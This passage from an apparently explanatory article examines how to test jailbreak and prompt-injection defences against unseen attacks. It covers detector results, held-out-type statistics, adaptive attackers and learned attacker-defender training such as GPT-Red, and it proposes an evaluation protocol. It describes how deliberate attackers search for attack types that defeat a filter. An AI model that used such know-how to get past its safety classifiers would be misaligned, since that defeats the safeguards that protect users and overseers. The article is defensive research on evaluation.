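Published filters may perform poorly on jailbreaks from a particular period even before attackers adapt to them. Piet and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, on their collection. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 86.9% of jailbreaks, while their own detector, without updates, caught 98.0%. Their detector had an advantage because it was trained on the first month of the same collection.

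Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

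Amodei gave no detection rates in that statement and did not specify the standard. The company also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

Waiting for a better filter reduces the harm done before an update can help. If the filter in the crossword incident had stopped half of the successful attacks from the first day, 750 would have succeeded before the update instead of 1,500, even with the same delays. The company could not have measured that improvement in advance, because nobody had yet written the crossword jailbreak.

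## What a test on held-out attacks can show

Nobody can test a model on an attack that hasn't been invented, so researchers use known attacks as stand-ins. They train the model on some attack types and test it on others held out of training. The earlier results on unseen attacks, for image classifiers and malware detectors, come from tests of this kind. Good results are useful evidence, but they support a narrower claim than "robust to unseen attacks".

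### Twelve out of twelve

Suppose a model withstands all 12 held-out types in a test, meaning that its accuracy under each one stays above a limit the tester set in advance. Suppose also that the tester drew the 12 types at random from all possible types, and that the model would fail against a share p of these. The chance of a perfect result is then

(1 − p)^12

If 22% of attack types could defeat the model, the chance of a perfect test result would be about 5%, and a larger share would make that result even less likely. After a perfect result, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is at most about 22%, which means that more than one type in five could still defeat the model.

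| Types tested | Failures | 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 53% |
| 12 | 0 | 22% |
| 12 | 1 | 34% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Testing each type at many strengths adds less evidence than it seems to, because different strengths of one type tend to exploit the same weakness. If a model withstood all 180 attacks in MultiRobustBench and each were a separate random draw, the limit would be 1.7%. But the sample is closer to nine draws, one for each type, and the limit for nine draws is 28%.

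More test inputs don't solve the problem either. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, a detector for prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers trained it four times, each time leaving out a different family of attacks and then testing it on that family. With about 1,000 attack prompts in each test, it caught 99.98% of them on average and raised no false alarms. This is strong evidence that it would catch other prompts from those four families. But even if the four families were drawn at random, up to 53% of all families could still evade it.

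Researchers choose held-out types from the published attacks that they can run. The sample is therefore never a random draw from all possible attacks, and it cannot include a type that nobody has thought of.

### An attacker who chooses the type

Even a valid limit on p would be of little use for predicting the success of a deliberate attacker, who doesn't choose which attack type to use at random. Suppose only 1% of types defeat a model. An attacker who tries random types on a copy of the model has a 63% chance of finding one that works within 100 tries, and a 95% chance within 300. The attacker can then use that type every time. Someone who studies the defence first may need far fewer tries.

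Testers need to let the attacker respond to the defence, which researchers call adaptive evaluation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that language-model defences that had looked strong on fixed tests mostly failed against attackers who adapted to the defence.

### The choice of held-out types

A tester's choice of which attack types to hold out can largely determine the result. In the twelve-attack experiment of Dai and colleagues (2025), one CIFAR-10 model was trained only on ℓ2 attacks, without a penalty, and had 70.02% accuracy under those attacks. The table shows its average accuracy under three possible selections of unseen types.

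| Held-out types | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Gabor noise, JPEG, wood grain, glitch | 70.6 |
| StAdv, pixel, snow | 13.5 |
| All eleven unseen types | 41.9 |

With the first selection, the model seems to resist unseen attacks as well as it resists the attack it trained on, but with the second it seems nearly defenceless against them.

Adding more attack types to the test helps only if they differ from each other and from the training attacks. *SoK* (2025) reviews how researchers test defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. It recommends testing diverse categories of attack rather than simply more attacks.

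### Settings chosen with the held-out types in view

A held-out attack type is no longer unseen if the developer uses results on it to choose the model. In MultiRobustBench, as Dai and colleagues (2023) define it, a defender may use only known attacks for model selection. The 2025 experiments follow this rule by reporting the stage of training with the best results on known attacks.

Every other setting must also be chosen without using results on the held-out attack. In those experiments, doubling the weight of the logit penalty hardly changed ℓ2 accuracy but greatly raised StAdv accuracy. The ℓ2 results alone would give a developer little reason to prefer either weight. If the developer also checked StAdv, they would choose the heavier penalty and could then report robustness to an "unseen" attack, even though they had used that attack to choose the weight.

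This kind of selection also invalidates the confidence limit. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, and each produces a model that is vulnerable to 22% of attack types. Each model has a 5% chance of withstanding 12 randomly chosen types. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one model withstands all 12, and the developer could publish that model with a perfect score.

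### Weak searches and high averages

A weak search for attacks makes a model look more robust than it is. This problem is often worst for held-out attack types, because researchers have spent years improving searches for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and much less time on searches for other types.

Some defences hide the gradients that an attack uses to find a model's errors, without removing the errors. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had seemed reliable did much worse under AutoAttack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) rank defences publicly using AutoAttack, but exclude three kinds of model that it may not test properly: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those that make random choices, and those that solve an optimisation problem for every input. They also invite outsiders to design attacks for individual defences, so that developers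 don't simply adapt to AutoAttack.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that unverified attack implementations and unequal computing budgets can create a false sense of security. Their AttackBench compares implementations under the same conditions so that testers can choose the most effective one.

Even with strong searches, a model's average score over many attacks can rise while its score against the worst attack falls. Dai and colleagues (2023) found that, during perceptual adversarial training, the average generally rose but the worst-case score fell because the models became weaker against elastic warping. A developer who used the average to decide when to stop would train for longer than one who used the worst-case score.

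### The order in which attacks arrive

Dai and colleagues (2024) point out that a defence may adapt more easily to attacks in one order than in another, so testing a single order can be unfair. The 2025 experiments covered two of the 24 possible orders for four attacks. On CIFAR-10, when sampling by error was used without the penalty, switching the order changed final union accuracy by 7.79 points. Adding the penalty raised that accuracy by at most 5.48 points.

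The order in which attacks are added to training also affects results on attacks that are still unseen. With the penalty and sampling, accuracy under ReColor fell slightly in the StAdv round and rose by nearly nine points in the ℓ∞ round. A tester could report the figure from any stage as the method's robustness to an unseen attack.

### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

A developer can train a model against a second model that keeps looking for new attacks, instead of against a fixed list. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried this with jailbreaks in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*. The attacker model started with strategies from ten research papers. The defender started as RR, a language model already trained to resist jailbreaks.

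In each round, the attacker trains against a fixed version of the defender, and the method stores the prompts that succeed. The defender then learns to refuse those prompts, using refusals supplied by a third model. Its training data also include 20,000 ordinary conversations to keep it helpful, and questions from a collection designed to expose excessive refusals. Every update starts from the original RR model instead of the latest version, to limit forgetting.

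The researchers ran two rounds. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each version of the defender.

| Attack | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six known attacks, average | 15.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Attacker model from round 1 | 73 | 4 | – |
| Attacker model from round 2 | – | 9 | 7 |
| AutoDAN, UAT and AutoPrompt, each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FewShot | 3.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
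| Simple Adaptive Attack | 100 | 96 | 38 |

The paper calls the attacker model's prompts unseen attacks. The prompts were written for 100 harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the same attacker, in this version or earlier ones, had also written the prompts that the defender trained on. The test therefore shows that the defender learned to resist this attacker on new requests.

The fall from 9% to 7% in the second round is a difference of two requests, which could easily be chance. The 7% was also measured before the attacker had trained against the final defender. After the first update, training against the updated defender raised the attacker's success rate from 4% to 9%.

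The last five attacks in the table come from outside the system and were not among the attacker's starting strategies. Three of them never succeeded against the original model, so they could not show an improvement. The average success rate of the five fell from 20.75% to 7.85%, and nearly all of that drop comes from Simple Adaptive Attack. The size of the drop depends on the scoring method. A fixed rule gave Simple Adaptive Attack a 100% success rate against the original model, but a language model used as a judge rated most of the same attempts as failures.

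The first update cut the attacker model's success rate by 69 points and Simple Adaptive Attack's by four. The second update cut the attacker model's rate by two points and Simple Adaptive Attack's by 58. Resistance to the attacker model was therefore a poor predictor of resistance to the held-out attack.

### Whether learned attackers find new types

The people who set up a learned attacker's training decide which kinds of attack it can search for. Wang and colleagues' attacker wrote single messages, so it could not discover an attack that needs a long conversation, however well it learned. Within that limit, its methods changed. Fictional scenarios and role-play made up about 25% of its successful strategies in the first round and less than 5% in the second. It also produced a strategy that resembles published multi-message attacks, which were not in the ten papers. But it started as a language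 model trained on large amounts of text, so it may have already learned the strategy from that text.

Other learned attackers have come to use a narrower range of attacks as they trained. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender in alternation, as *MAGIC* (2026) also does. Their attacker ended up using a few ways of framing its requests. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the defender on four sets of test prompts, before and after training with attackers of two sizes.

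| Test prompts | Before | Smaller attacker | Larger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| DAN | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Training with the larger attacker reduced successful attacks by 93% on WildGuardTest but by only 39% on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that people had used in practice. The researchers suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the weaker result. They tried to make its wording more varied, but its main strategy did not change. With AdvGame, another method that trains both sides, the attack success rate on DAN was 10.3%, so joint training does not always leave this weakness.

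Training an attacker against many defenders can keep its attacks varied. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that OpenAI trained this way. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker had often settled on a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the new attacker's prompt injections and held out the stronger half of a set of attacks, one data set from each area of use, and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in the best case.

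These tests are more demanding than repeating the training attacks, but they still rely largely on the attacker that supplied the training data. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a fixed collection that people wrote for a 2025 competition. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red does not. A stronger test would use people or a separately trained attacker that had no part in training the defender.

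### A protocol with three separate results

Dai and colleagues (2024) call for a standard benchmark that also counts how long each update takes. An examiner who is independent of the developer could measure retention, transfer to unseen attacks and speed of recovery separately, as follows:

1. List known attack types, put related types into groups, and draw some groups at random to keep secret.
2. Have the developer fix the training method and all its settings, using only the remaining groups.
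3. Attack the first model with every secret group before revealing any of them.
4. Reveal one secret group at a time, and measure how long the developer takes to update the model.
5. After each update, attack the model again with all the earlier groups and with those still secret.
6. Repeat the sequence in several random orders, starting from the first model each time and leaving the method unchanged.

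In every step, the examiner should adapt the searches to the current model.

| Part | What to report | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy under each earlier attack and union accuracy, after every update | "The updated model still resists these attacks, as far as these searches can tell." |
| Transfer | Accuracy under each secret type before training on it, and the lowest of these | "The model withstood this many groups drawn at random from this list." |
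| Recovery | Time from each reveal until the model meets its target on all known attacks | "Given a full description of an attack like these, we can restore this level of robustness in this time." |

To measure retention, the examiner should compare the model's accuracy under each attack with its accuracy just after it was trained on that attack. Without this comparison, low accuracy could mean either that the model forgot how to resist the attack or that it never learned to. Good retention does not support any claim about attack types absent from training.

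For transfer, drawing the attack groups at random makes the statistics valid, but only for the examiner's list. Suppose the list has 60 groups and the first model withstands every type in 12 randomly drawn groups. The examiner can then say with 95% confidence that at most 11 of the 60 groups contain a type that would defeat it. The model must face all 12 groups before its first update, because each update produces a different model. The result doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the type. To test that case, the examiner can let a separate team use any attack it likes and report how long it takes to find one that works. If the team finds none, the developer can claim only that this team failed within the time and computing power it had.

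Recovery time should be measured until the model meets its target, which may not coincide with the end of the planned training passes. In the 2025 experiments by Dai and colleagues, the fine-tuning times cover all ten passes, while the times for training from scratch stop at the best stage, so neither shows when a model first reached a given level of robustness. A stricter test would start timing when the first attack reaches the deployed model and give the developer only the altered inputs, without labels or a description. The measured time would then include noticing and labeling the new attack, which took three of the four days in the crossword incident.
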